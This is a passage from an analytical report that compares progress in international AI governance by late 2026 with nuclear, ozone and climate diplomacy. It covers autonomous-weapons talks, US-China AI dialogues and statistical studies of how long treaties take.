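The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, the 128 parties agreed to keep talking until 2028. In the final text, they undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by then, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This wording allows work on a draft to continue but does not commit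 anyone to accept the draft or make it law.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, to hold additional consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Supporters of a treaty could ask the Assembly to vote to start negotiations. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013, after talks that required consensus had failed. Russia would probably stay out of a treaty made this way, and other countries that make the weapons might too.

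A separate series of conferences on military AI has lost support. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in The Hague in February 2023. At the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

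### The United States and China: from Geneva to Washington

President Biden and President Xi met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint text. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The clearest statement the two countries have made together came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the principle as national policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Neither leader announced a way to verify compliance, which would be very hard because foreign inspectors would need access to the most secret system a nuclear power has.

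The Trump administration resumed the contact in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, reported that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, described the subject more narrowly as AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The Soviets had similarly hoped to learn about the American program through the atomic energy talks of the 1940s.

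The dialogue has met at least once, during the eighth round of trade consultations between American and Chinese officials, held in the United States in September 2026. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the Americans brought to the same talks a proposal for an alert system covering AI incidents that threatened national security.

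Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results on 26 September. The American account is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese one, from the state news agency. Both governments confirm three things:

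- They have set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
- They will hold another exchange in the autumn.
- They will establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ in small ways. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of artificial intelligence, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and did not mention a change of name.

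The incident channel is the more practical of the two arrangements, and some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". A government that saw a dangerous AI system spreading through its networks could use the channel to ask whether the other government had lost control of the system or was attacking. But neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what notice each would have to give the other. Unless they settle those points privately, each country can decide for itself whether an event is serious enough to report, and a government embarrassed by an accident has good reason to decide it is not.

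The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The promise does not mention AI, but the memorandum would give military officers a way to talk if an AI system caused an incident at sea or in the air. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to make the relationship between the two countries more durable. The same report, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

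A few days after the summit, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An American official who agreed in the dialogue to draft common rules would have to explain how that differed from global governance. The White House could still accept a deal with China alone, since Kratsios objected to international control and a bilateral agreement need not involve any international body.

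It is harder to tell whether the promised November round took place. On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the two countries had launched a new dialogue. He could have meant a new session or only the September arrangement. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November by the Chinese business publication Caixin, still listed the next session for November. The Korea Times had read the September wording as referring to the leaders' own November meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the whole exchange may have been a few minutes of conversation between Trump and Xi.

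In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from exchanging views to discussing duties, which neither government has publicly agreed to do.

### Shenzhen, 18 days after the window

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. He described the agreement in three ways, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human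 involvement.

Under the first version a drone could not choose its own target, but under the other two it could, as long as a person had ordered the operation. The broad version would restrict weapons that armed forces already want to use, while the narrow one would prohibit little that commanders now plan to do.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is similar to what Bessent described, but it is Xi's own proposal, it covers AI in general, and the account does not give Trump's answer. Both governments thus support human control in principle, but only the American side has said that they agreed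 to apply it to military operations. Xi may well have accepted this in conversation, since he had accepted the nuclear version in Lima two years before. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell which of Bessent's three versions he accepted, if any.

Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

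The three-year window closed on 1 November. The September understandings fall inside it, but the Shenzhen meeting took place 18 days after it closed, and the decision on autonomous weapons came two days later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States is hosting the summit and, according to Stan, has asked the group not to govern AI.

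## How long treaties usually take: statistical studies

Three historical cases are too few to show how long treaties usually take, because one unusual year in any of them changes the result. Several scholars have gathered larger samples, from a few dozen treaties to more than a hundred, but they usually timed only one stage, such as negotiation or the wait for ratification.

### From the start of talks to a deal

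Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, wrote that researchers knew very little about what happens while states bargain. They built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements on various subjects, recording how long each negotiation lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test what makes talks longer. She found that when an intergovernmental organization such as the UN made the first proposal, talks ran longer for security agreements but shorter for agreements on other subjects.

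This is hard to apply to AI, which governments treat as a security matter in some meetings and a development matter in others. The cause is also uncertain. An organization may be more likely to make the first move when the main powers are reluctant, in which case their reluctance would explain the slow talks.

Agreements with an expiry date also seem to take less time to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long as short-term ones. A government has more reason to hold out for good terms if it expects to be bound by them indefinitely.

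The most exact measurement of negotiating time comes from a study of trade. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose used news archives to date the negotiations of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They counted from the day governments announced that they would negotiate to the day the governments reached a deal, which was often weeks or months before the signing ceremony. The average was 28 months, with wide variation.

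Moser and Rose estimated the likelihood that unfinished talks will end in a deal at any given moment. They found that doubling the number of countries cuts that likelihood by a little over a third, and including countries from more than one region cuts it by about half. Richer countries and those that trade more finished sooner. They also list the global rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

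| Round | Began | Countries | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 months |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 months |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 months |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 months |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 months |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 months |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 months |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 months |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | Unfinished after 123 months |

Moser and Rose conclude that trade rounds have consistently taken longer as the number of participants has grown. This is only roughly right, since the 38 countries at Torquay finished sooner than the 26 at Geneva in 1955. But no round with more than 60 countries finished within three years. If governments had opened worldwide treaty talks on AI at Bletchley and moved at that pace, they would not have finished by November 2026.

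The climate convention is a strong counterexample. Delegates from more than 150 states adopted it 15 months after their first session. They did so by leaving out binding limits, whereas a trade round sets specific duties for each country. But detail alone does not make talks slow. In 1947, 23 countries meeting in Geneva agreed to reduce 45,000 tariffs in half a year.

### From adoption to ratification

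Other researchers measure from the day a treaty is adopted. Spector and Korula (1992), in *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process*, measured the time from adoption until the treaty took effect in each country. The average was 5.8 years for 33 environmental treaties open to all states and adopted between 1921 and 1989. Treaties on a single issue took 4.75 years, and those on several issues took 7.2. Treaties that restricted industry took the longest, apparently because businesses with something to lose joined the domestic debate.

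In a second sample, of 61 treaties from 1972 onwards, European countries took an average of 4.2 years. Communist and democratic governments took about equally long, although Spector and Korula had expected democracies to be slower. Korula (1992) broke down the same European data by subject in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years and those on seas and rivers took 5.2. She attributes the difference to press coverage, lobbying and the work of scientists.

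These figures include the delays of countries that join after a treaty is already in force, so they do not measure how long a treaty needs to become law. A country that joins fifteen years late adds fifteen years to the calculation. The climate convention took less than two years to enter into force, and the Vienna Convention on ozone took three and a half.

Spector and Korula also found that the wait had shortened over the decades, to about three years for treaties from the 1980s. Much of that drop probably comes from their method. They used a UN list published in 1991, which could include countries that took 60 years to join a treaty from the 1920s, but only those that joined a 1985 treaty within about six years. Many of the atmospheric treaties were recent, so the same flaw may explain part of their apparent speed.

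Some signatories never ratify. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues studied this problem in *Signed but Not Sealed*, using Uppsala University's database of 128 arms control agreements. The share of signatories that had not ratified was 28 percent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty. In newer UN records, the share for the nuclear ban is lower, at 22 percent (21 of 95 signatories).

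The researchers tested whether a treaty's design explains the gap, looking at the number of verification methods, whether the treaty has procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it has two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant effect. Treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, contrary to the worry that verification scares countries away.

This evidence is modest. The team did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, and a few agreements account for most of the gap, so they could easily have missed a real effect of design. Their explanation is domestic politics, which they take from earlier research and individual cases. The US Senate, for example, must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Spector and Korula's finding that treaties on several issues take longer is consistent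 with this, because a treaty that affects more ministries and industries gives more people at home a reason to object.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet late by these measures. No state had ratified it by the end of 2025, about 16 months after it opened for signature, but European countries took more than four years on average to join an environmental treaty.

### Why arms control takes longer, or never happens

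Negotiators of arms control treaties give much longer estimates. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation, a space security organization, identified 35 arms control treaties and examined ten in detail. Bennett also interviewed 21 diplomats, officials and researchers, and concluded that most of the treaties were "decades in the making".

Much of that time passes before formal negotiations begin. Officials and scientists work out definitions and inspection methods, sometimes within a single government, and wait until political conditions allow talks to start. According to the interviewees, some countries worked on ways to verify a chemical weapons ban for 30 years before the 1992 convention, which the end of the Cold War made possible. Opportunities can also disappear, as when the United States and the Soviet Union dropped a planned ban on anti-satellite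 weapons after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

"Decades" is a loose measure because Bennett counts from the first known idea for a treaty, and almost any idea has earlier versions. The ten treaties are also not typical, since Bennett chose them partly for their many ratifications, good compliance and success in reducing harm. Bennett also acknowledges that the interviewees lean toward a Western view. The finding that preparation begins long before a mandate is more reliable, because many interviewees described it for different treaties.

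Bennett found that talks are harder when the technology also has civilian uses or when states insist on inspections. Outside the nuclear field, states have mostly restricted weapons that their armed forces no longer needed much. AI is a difficult case on those points because companies sell it for civilian work and the main military powers want more of it.

Some arms treaties have come quickly. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes how a group of states lost patience in 2007 with consensus talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. They set a goal and a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote, and adopted a convention in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. A treaty can move fast without the countries that would have to give up the most, but it does not bind them.

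Wan and colleagues also sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database, from 1817 to 2021, by how compliance is checked. Some have independent inspectors, some rely on countries' own reports, and others only let members raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight. (A heading in the article applies this figure to weapons, but the researchers counted agreements.) States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. An AI agreement would therefore have many precedents if it had no verification, but few from this century if it had inspectors.

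Arms control agreements are rare. The 128 in the database amount to about six a decade across all countries and weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to the difficulty of monitoring. In principle, rivals should prefer a deal, because they could keep the same balance of power and spend less on weapons. But inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, and what they see may help its rival attack it. When no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the countries go on arming.

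Coe and Vaynman tested this theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory covers a large part of the problem. But three chosen cases cannot show how often monitoring is the main obstacle. The theory also fits the Soviet fear in 1946 that international inspectors would find targets for American bombers.

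### What the samples leave out

Most of these averages are too low because researchers counted only signed treaties, leaving out talks that collapsed or are still going on. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, and a small invented example shows how large it can be.

Suppose ten groups of governments opened talks six years ago. Four reached a deal, after 1, 2, 2.5 and 4.5 years, and the other six are still talking. A researcher who looks only at signed agreements would report an average of 2.5 years. Even if the other six talks all ended today, the average for the ten would be 4.6 years.

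| | Signed agreements only | All ten talks |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2.5 years | At least 4.6 years |
| Finished within three years | 3 of 4 | 3 of 10 |

The second row matters more for judging AI. In the full group, seven of the ten talks had produced nothing after three years, a pace that would seem unusually slow to someone who looked only at signed agreements.

The average for trade rounds also depends on whether unfinished talks are included. The eight completed rounds took 32 months on average. Adding the Doha round, which was still under way when Moser and Rose wrote, raises the average to 42 months, even though only its length up to then is counted. Their statistical method can handle unfinished talks by treating the time elapsed as a minimum, but all 88 agreements in their sample had been signed. If talks among many countries tend to collapse, leaving them out also makes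 the number of countries seem to matter less than it does.

Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, tracked attempts by the United States and Canada since 1975, including failed ones, to negotiate trade agreements and investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad. They included an attempt if governments announced it and met at least once. They counted a negotiation for a Canadian investment treaty as failed if the two sides had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next year.

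About half of the trade negotiations and a third of the investment negotiations failed, and the failed talks lasted 1,137 months in total. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months before giving up and dealing with Honduras alone. Failure was more likely when the agenda was broad or a new leader took office. Rivalry between countries could also end talks. The United States, for example, broke off investment negotiations with China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Few agreements failed at ratification, perhaps because governments abandon a deal early if they expect their parliaments to reject it.

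Konken and Lee's data were an early version and covered two rich countries, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. But if close to half of trade talks fail, 28 months is typical only of those that succeed.

Konken and Lee also found 54 American "framework agreements" on trade and investment, short declarations of about three to five pages that officials often settled in one or two meetings. They found no failed attempts to negotiate one. The agreements were meant to lead to full treaties but seldom did, particularly in South Asia and the Middle East. The joint declarations on AI are similarly easy to agree on, so their number is weak evidence of whether a treaty will follow.

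The same bias affects the choice of historical cases. People remember the nuclear, ozone and climate talks because each problem eventually got lasting treaties and institutions. A fairer selection would also include problems that never did. Bennett's example is a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, which governments have discussed for decades without starting formal negotiations. Governments also failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio conference. Adding such cases would make three years without an AI treaty look more ordinary. But it would also raise the estimated chance that AI is one of the problems that never get a treaty, and if it is, a normal early pace is not reassuring.

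### A clock that has not started

Even a sample free of this bias would be hard to use for AI, because the researchers measure time from an event that, for AI, either has not happened or cannot be dated.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | General-purpose AI in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and Rose | Governments announce negotiations | They reach a deal | No announcement |
| Konken and Lee | Governments announce negotiations and meet once | Agreement or failure | No negotiations to count |
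| Spector and Korula | Delegates adopt a treaty | It takes effect in each country | No treaty |
| Bennett | First known idea for a treaty | Adoption and entry into force | Many proposals, no agreed first date |

The American and Chinese governments have announced talks on AI, but only to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents. The autonomous weapons talks have a deadline. Counted from 2014, they have lasted twelve years, more than four years longer than the Uruguay Round.

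The 28-month average for trade agreements therefore does not show that AI diplomacy, 36 months after Bletchley, is eight months late. Treating the elapsed time as zero because governments have not agreed to negotiate would also be a mistake, since it would excuse any delay. In the three historical cases, the wait between the first joint warning and an instruction to work on a response ranged from ten weeks for nuclear weapons to more than four years for ozone. The large samples include no comparable figure, so these three cases remain the best evidence on that wait.

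## The four cases scored on the same scale

The table gives each case's answers to the six questions on the last day of its three-year window.

| Question | Nuclear, November 1948 | Ozone, March 1980 | Climate, December 1991 | AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mandate | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Draft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
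| Binding text | No | No | No | Partly |
| Limit | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Most of these answers are fairly clear from the record. The disputed ones are mainly in the AI column, because governments have started several efforts that almost qualify as a step on the scale.

### Does AI diplomacy have a negotiating mandate?

The question about a mandate matters most, because two of the three historical cases had a mandate. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and the dialogue between the United States and China could each justify a better answer than "no" for AI.

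The Council of Europe's negotiators finished a treaty, but not in response to the danger named at Bletchley. If it counted, so would the convention on cross-border air pollution, which European and North American governments adopted in November 1979, four months before the ozone window closed. That convention deals with harmful gases in the air, but it would be strange to count it as progress on CFCs. Even a reader who finds the Council's subject close enough could only answer "partly", since China did not take part.

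The Geneva talks have a better claim. The United States, China and Russia all take part, and the instruction to prepare elements of an instrument dates from November 2023, within the period compared. Preparing "elements" is less than drafting a treaty, but this scale counts the General Assembly's January 1946 instruction as a mandate, and that asked only for proposals. The experts were due to hold their last session in September 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by DENIC, the organization that runs Germany's internet domain. On 11 November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) still described the group as moving toward a legally binding instrument. Ten days later the review conference ended without opening negotiations.

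Whether to count these talks is the closest call in the table. The objection is that autonomous weapons are a different problem from general-purpose models. A reader who sees such weapons as a small part of the same danger would answer "partly".

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing involves the right countries and a suitable subject, but its only task is to exchange views, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The incident channel could change this answer, because the two governments would have to write down how it works. But as of 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An instruction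 to officials to draft rules for the channel would earn only "partly", because the channel would cover a small part of the danger.

### The other disputed answers

AI scores "partly" on assessment. It has two expert bodies that report regularly, but the United States has backed away from both. It declined to support the second *International AI Safety Report* and voted against the members of the UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report and described its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Some readers would answer "yes" because Americans serve on the panel and its work continues. The rule gives "partly" to a body that a key state rejects, because an expert body helps negotiators most when every government at the table accepts its facts. American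 officials accepted the IPCC's first report in 1990, although they disagreed about what to do next.

The nuclear case also gets "partly" on assessment. The UN Atomic Energy Commission reported three times, but its members were government delegates who wrote mostly about control. Its scientific committee, which included a Soviet member, produced one joint study in 1946 and found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible.

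The "yes" for a climate draft is less certain, because delegates still had only rival proposals when the window closed. It scores "yes" because each proposal made clear which states would have to do what, which is the test here. If the test required a single text, climate would score "partly". The nuclear case also scores "yes" with rival plans, from the United States and the Soviet Union, but that score needs a caution because the Commission had suspended its work six months before the window closed.

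Governments have no draft text on AI to negotiate, and none has proposed one, although outsiders have suggested what it might look like. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from a research center at New York University, proposes a single framework instrument with annexes. It would cover shared scientific capacity, common tests for the most advanced models, wider access to the technology, and ways to make national rules work together.

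AI is ahead of all three historical cases on binding text. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. AI scores "partly" because the Act addresses the danger named at Bletchley, but only for the European market. The lead is narrow, because the EEC's decision on CFCs became law 17 days after the ozone window closed, and delegates adopted the climate convention five months after the climate window closed.

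AI does worst in the last row. By March 1980 the United States and a few other countries were ending most uses of CFCs in spray cans, and by December 1991 the European Community had a date for returning its emissions to the 1990 level. Governments have set no comparable ceiling on AI models, even for themselves. The EU's training threshold triggers duties but is not a cap. The Lima statement comes closer to a clear prohibition, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A generous reader could still answer "partly" because of it.

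AI companies have gone further than governments. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also hold back. The companies' decisions do not count toward the score because the question is about states, and a company can reverse its policy at any time.

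### AI against each of the other cases

The scores are mostly what the outline of the four histories would lead a reader to expect. Governments declared the danger of AI as clearly as any of the other dangers, and no case had a binding international limit after three years. AI trails the nuclear and climate cases on a mandate and a draft.

AI scores lower than expected in two places. Its scientific assessment has less support from a key state than the ozone and climate assessments had, and AI lacks the partial national limits that both of those cases had.

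AI compares best with ozone, with no clear leader between them. Neither had a mandate or a draft. AI has the stronger declaration and some binding law, while ozone had a better-supported expert committee and some national bans. Against the nuclear case, AI is ahead on binding text, level on three questions, and behind on the mandate and the draft. Against climate, it is ahead on one question, level on one and behind on four.

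The main gap remains even if AI gets the better answer in every disputed cell. It would then score "yes" on assessment and "partly" on the mandate, the draft and the limit, but it would still be behind the nuclear and climate cases on the mandate and the draft.

### How strong the evidence is

Three cases cannot settle what is normal, but simple arithmetic can put a ceiling on how much they should change anyone's mind. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance that something will happen in the next case from how often it happened before. If it happened in s of n earlier cases, the estimate is

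(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every underlying success rate p from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. After s successes in n cases, each rate gets a weight proportional to p^s(1 − p)^(n − s), and the weighted average of p is the fraction above. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three failures in a row don't imply that success is impossible.

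None of the three historical cases had a binding limit within its window. The chance that a normal case has one is therefore (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 1 in 5, and the chance that it has none is 4 in 5. If AI diplomacy is unusually weak, and weak diplomacy never produces a limit in three years, the chance of seeing no limit is 1. The absence of a limit is then 1 ÷ (4/5), or 1.25, times as likely if AI diplomacy is weak as if it is normal. This likelihood ratio is too close to 1 to be much evidence that AI diplomacy is weak.

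The missing mandate is stronger evidence. Two of the three earlier cases had a mandate, so a normal case has a 2 in 5 chance of having none, and the likelihood ratio is at most 2.5. The calculation depends on when the ozone case starts. If it starts with the Vienna Convention in March 1985, it has both a mandate and a binding limit within three years.

| Missing step | Ozone starts | Earlier cases that had it | Chance that a normal case lacks it | Highest ratio for "unusually weak" | Even odds rise to at most |
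|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | 1977 | 0 of 3 | 4 in 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Mandate | 1977 | 2 of 3 | 2 in 5 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Binding limit | 1985 | 1 of 3 | 3 in 5 | about 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Mandate | 1985 | 3 of 3 | 1 in 5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The last column applies to someone who initially thought "normal" and "unusually weak" were equally likely. The ratios are upper limits because even weak diplomacy sometimes gets a mandate. If it did so one time in five, the ratio with ozone starting in 1977 would be 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2.

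Multiplying the ratios for the limit and the mandate would be wrong. Governments that have not asked anyone to draft a treaty are very unlikely to have adopted one with limits, so the missing limit adds almost no evidence once the missing mandate is known. The missing draft adds none either, because the two historical cases that had a mandate were the same two that had a draft.

The answer still depends heavily on single events. Changing the date for one case doubles the mandate ratio from 2.5 to 5. Under Laplace's assumption, two successes in three cases give a 95 percent range of about 19 to 93 percent for the true rate. The ratio would be at most 1.2 at the bottom of that range and nearly 15 at the top. The cases are also not independent, since climate diplomats were copying the ozone treaties. They are famous partly because they led to treaties, and adding two forgotten problems on which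 governments never issued a mandate would make the record two of five and lower the ratio to 1.75.

How AI is scored matters as much as the history. A reader who counts the Geneva talks as a partial mandate cannot use the 2.5, because the rule only allows a yes or no. Rounding "partly" up to "yes" would make the mandate mild evidence that AI diplomacy is normal.

### Other start dates

Every case has a rival start date, and some of the rivals change many of the answers.

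| Case | Window | Declaration | Assessment | Mandate | Draft | Binding text | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | December 1945 to December 1948 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ozone | June 1974 to June 1977 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ozone | March 1985 to March 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | February 1979 to February 1982 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
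| Climate | October 1985 to October 1988 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Climate | December 1987 to December 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| AI | May 2019 to May 2022 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Changing the start date doesn't affect the nuclear answers, but it changes the ozone answers more than any others. If the ozone count starts in 1974, there is almost nothing to score, because UNEP had only just set up its coordinating committee by June 1977. The answer to every question is "yes" if the count starts in 1985.

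If climate's three years start with the General Assembly's earlier climate resolution, of 11 December 1987, they end ten days before the Assembly created the negotiating committee on 21 December 1990, so climate no longer counts as having a mandate. If ozone still starts in 1977, only the nuclear case then has a mandate, and AI's lack of one favors "unusually weak" by at most about 1.7 to 1.

Changing the start date of one case at a time makes it easy to reach a preferred answer, so it is fairer to apply the same rule to all four. One such rule starts the clock when scientists publicly warn that a technology or gas is dangerous. Ozone then took nearly three years, from Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper to the World Plan of Action, and climate took almost ten, from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 to resolution 43/53. For AI, Röhrlich points to the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023,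 in which hundreds of experts ranked the control of AI alongside the prevention of nuclear war. Governments met at Bletchley five months later, so by this rule AI diplomacy is fast, while ozone and climate score badly. The result is shaky because researchers had warned about advanced AI for years before 2023, and an earlier start would shrink or remove the advantage.

Counting from the OECD principles of May 2019 would instead make AI compare worse, because governments would have had seven and a half years. All three historical cases had received a mandate by that age, so AI would be the only one without one, and the ratio would be at most 5 to 1. The three-year scores would still be much like those of climate counted from 1985. By May 2022 AI would earn "partly" on a declaration and on assessment, and "no" on everything else. The "partly" on assessment is for the Global Partnership on AI,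 an expert forum that 14 countries and the EU founded in 2020 without China.

Counting from 2021 leads to the same conclusion. That year UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, which Hickok and colleagues call the first widely adopted global standard in that field. By that count, AI diplomacy was about five years old in November 2026, older than ozone diplomacy was when it got its mandate. Neither the OECD text nor the UNESCO one fits the rule used for the main table, but counting from either makes the verdict on AI worse.

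Under the main rule, ozone took the longest of the three historical cases to reach the start of work on a treaty. UNEP's Governing Council began that work four years and two months after the World Plan of Action. The same interval after Bletchley ends in January 2028. If governments have not asked anyone to draft an agreement on general-purpose AI by then, AI will have taken longer than ozone did.

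### What other assessments have concluded

Most published judgments on AI governance are negative, and they usually compare it with the danger or with earlier hopes, not with other diplomacy. A prominent recent one appeared nine days after the AI window closed, in the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, chaired this year's panel of 12 (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). In its takeaway on governance, one of 12 listed in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the panel describes a fragmented field that governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security, with little agreement among states on its direction.

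Some newspapers made this sound worse. In Russia, Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), relying on an article in Japan's Yomiuri, reported that international consultations on AI safety had brought "no progress", a phrase that does not appear in the panel's own takeaway on governance. According to Kommersant, the panel's reasons were that declarations had no legal force, the focus had shifted from safety to economic benefits, and the United States and China saw AI as a contest they must win.

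Taken literally, "no progress" is wrong. Since the previous AI100 report in 2021, the United States and China have jointly warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, an international body has begun regularly assessing the risks, and the EU has introduced legal duties on general-purpose models. There has been no progress on the mandate, the draft or the limit. The panel compared 2026 with 2021, which is a sensible way to study AI but cannot show whether five years of slow diplomacy are unusual. Chatham House's judgment that international AI governance has so far failed cannot show this either.

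*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) covers only the summits and reaches a narrower conclusion. It finds that the meetings have grown in size and participation, but that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat are limiting their effect on policy. It calls for a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas, technical meetings between summits, and separate tracks so that wide public participation does not crowd out work on the most advanced models. Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, is one of the 14 authors, so the group has first-hand knowledge of the summits.

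The scores support their diagnosis, since four summits produced declarations and a scientific report but no instruction to draft anything. Their remedies alone would not change any answer on the scale. Ozone experts met regularly from 1977, and their work helped the later negotiators, but there was no mandate until 1981.

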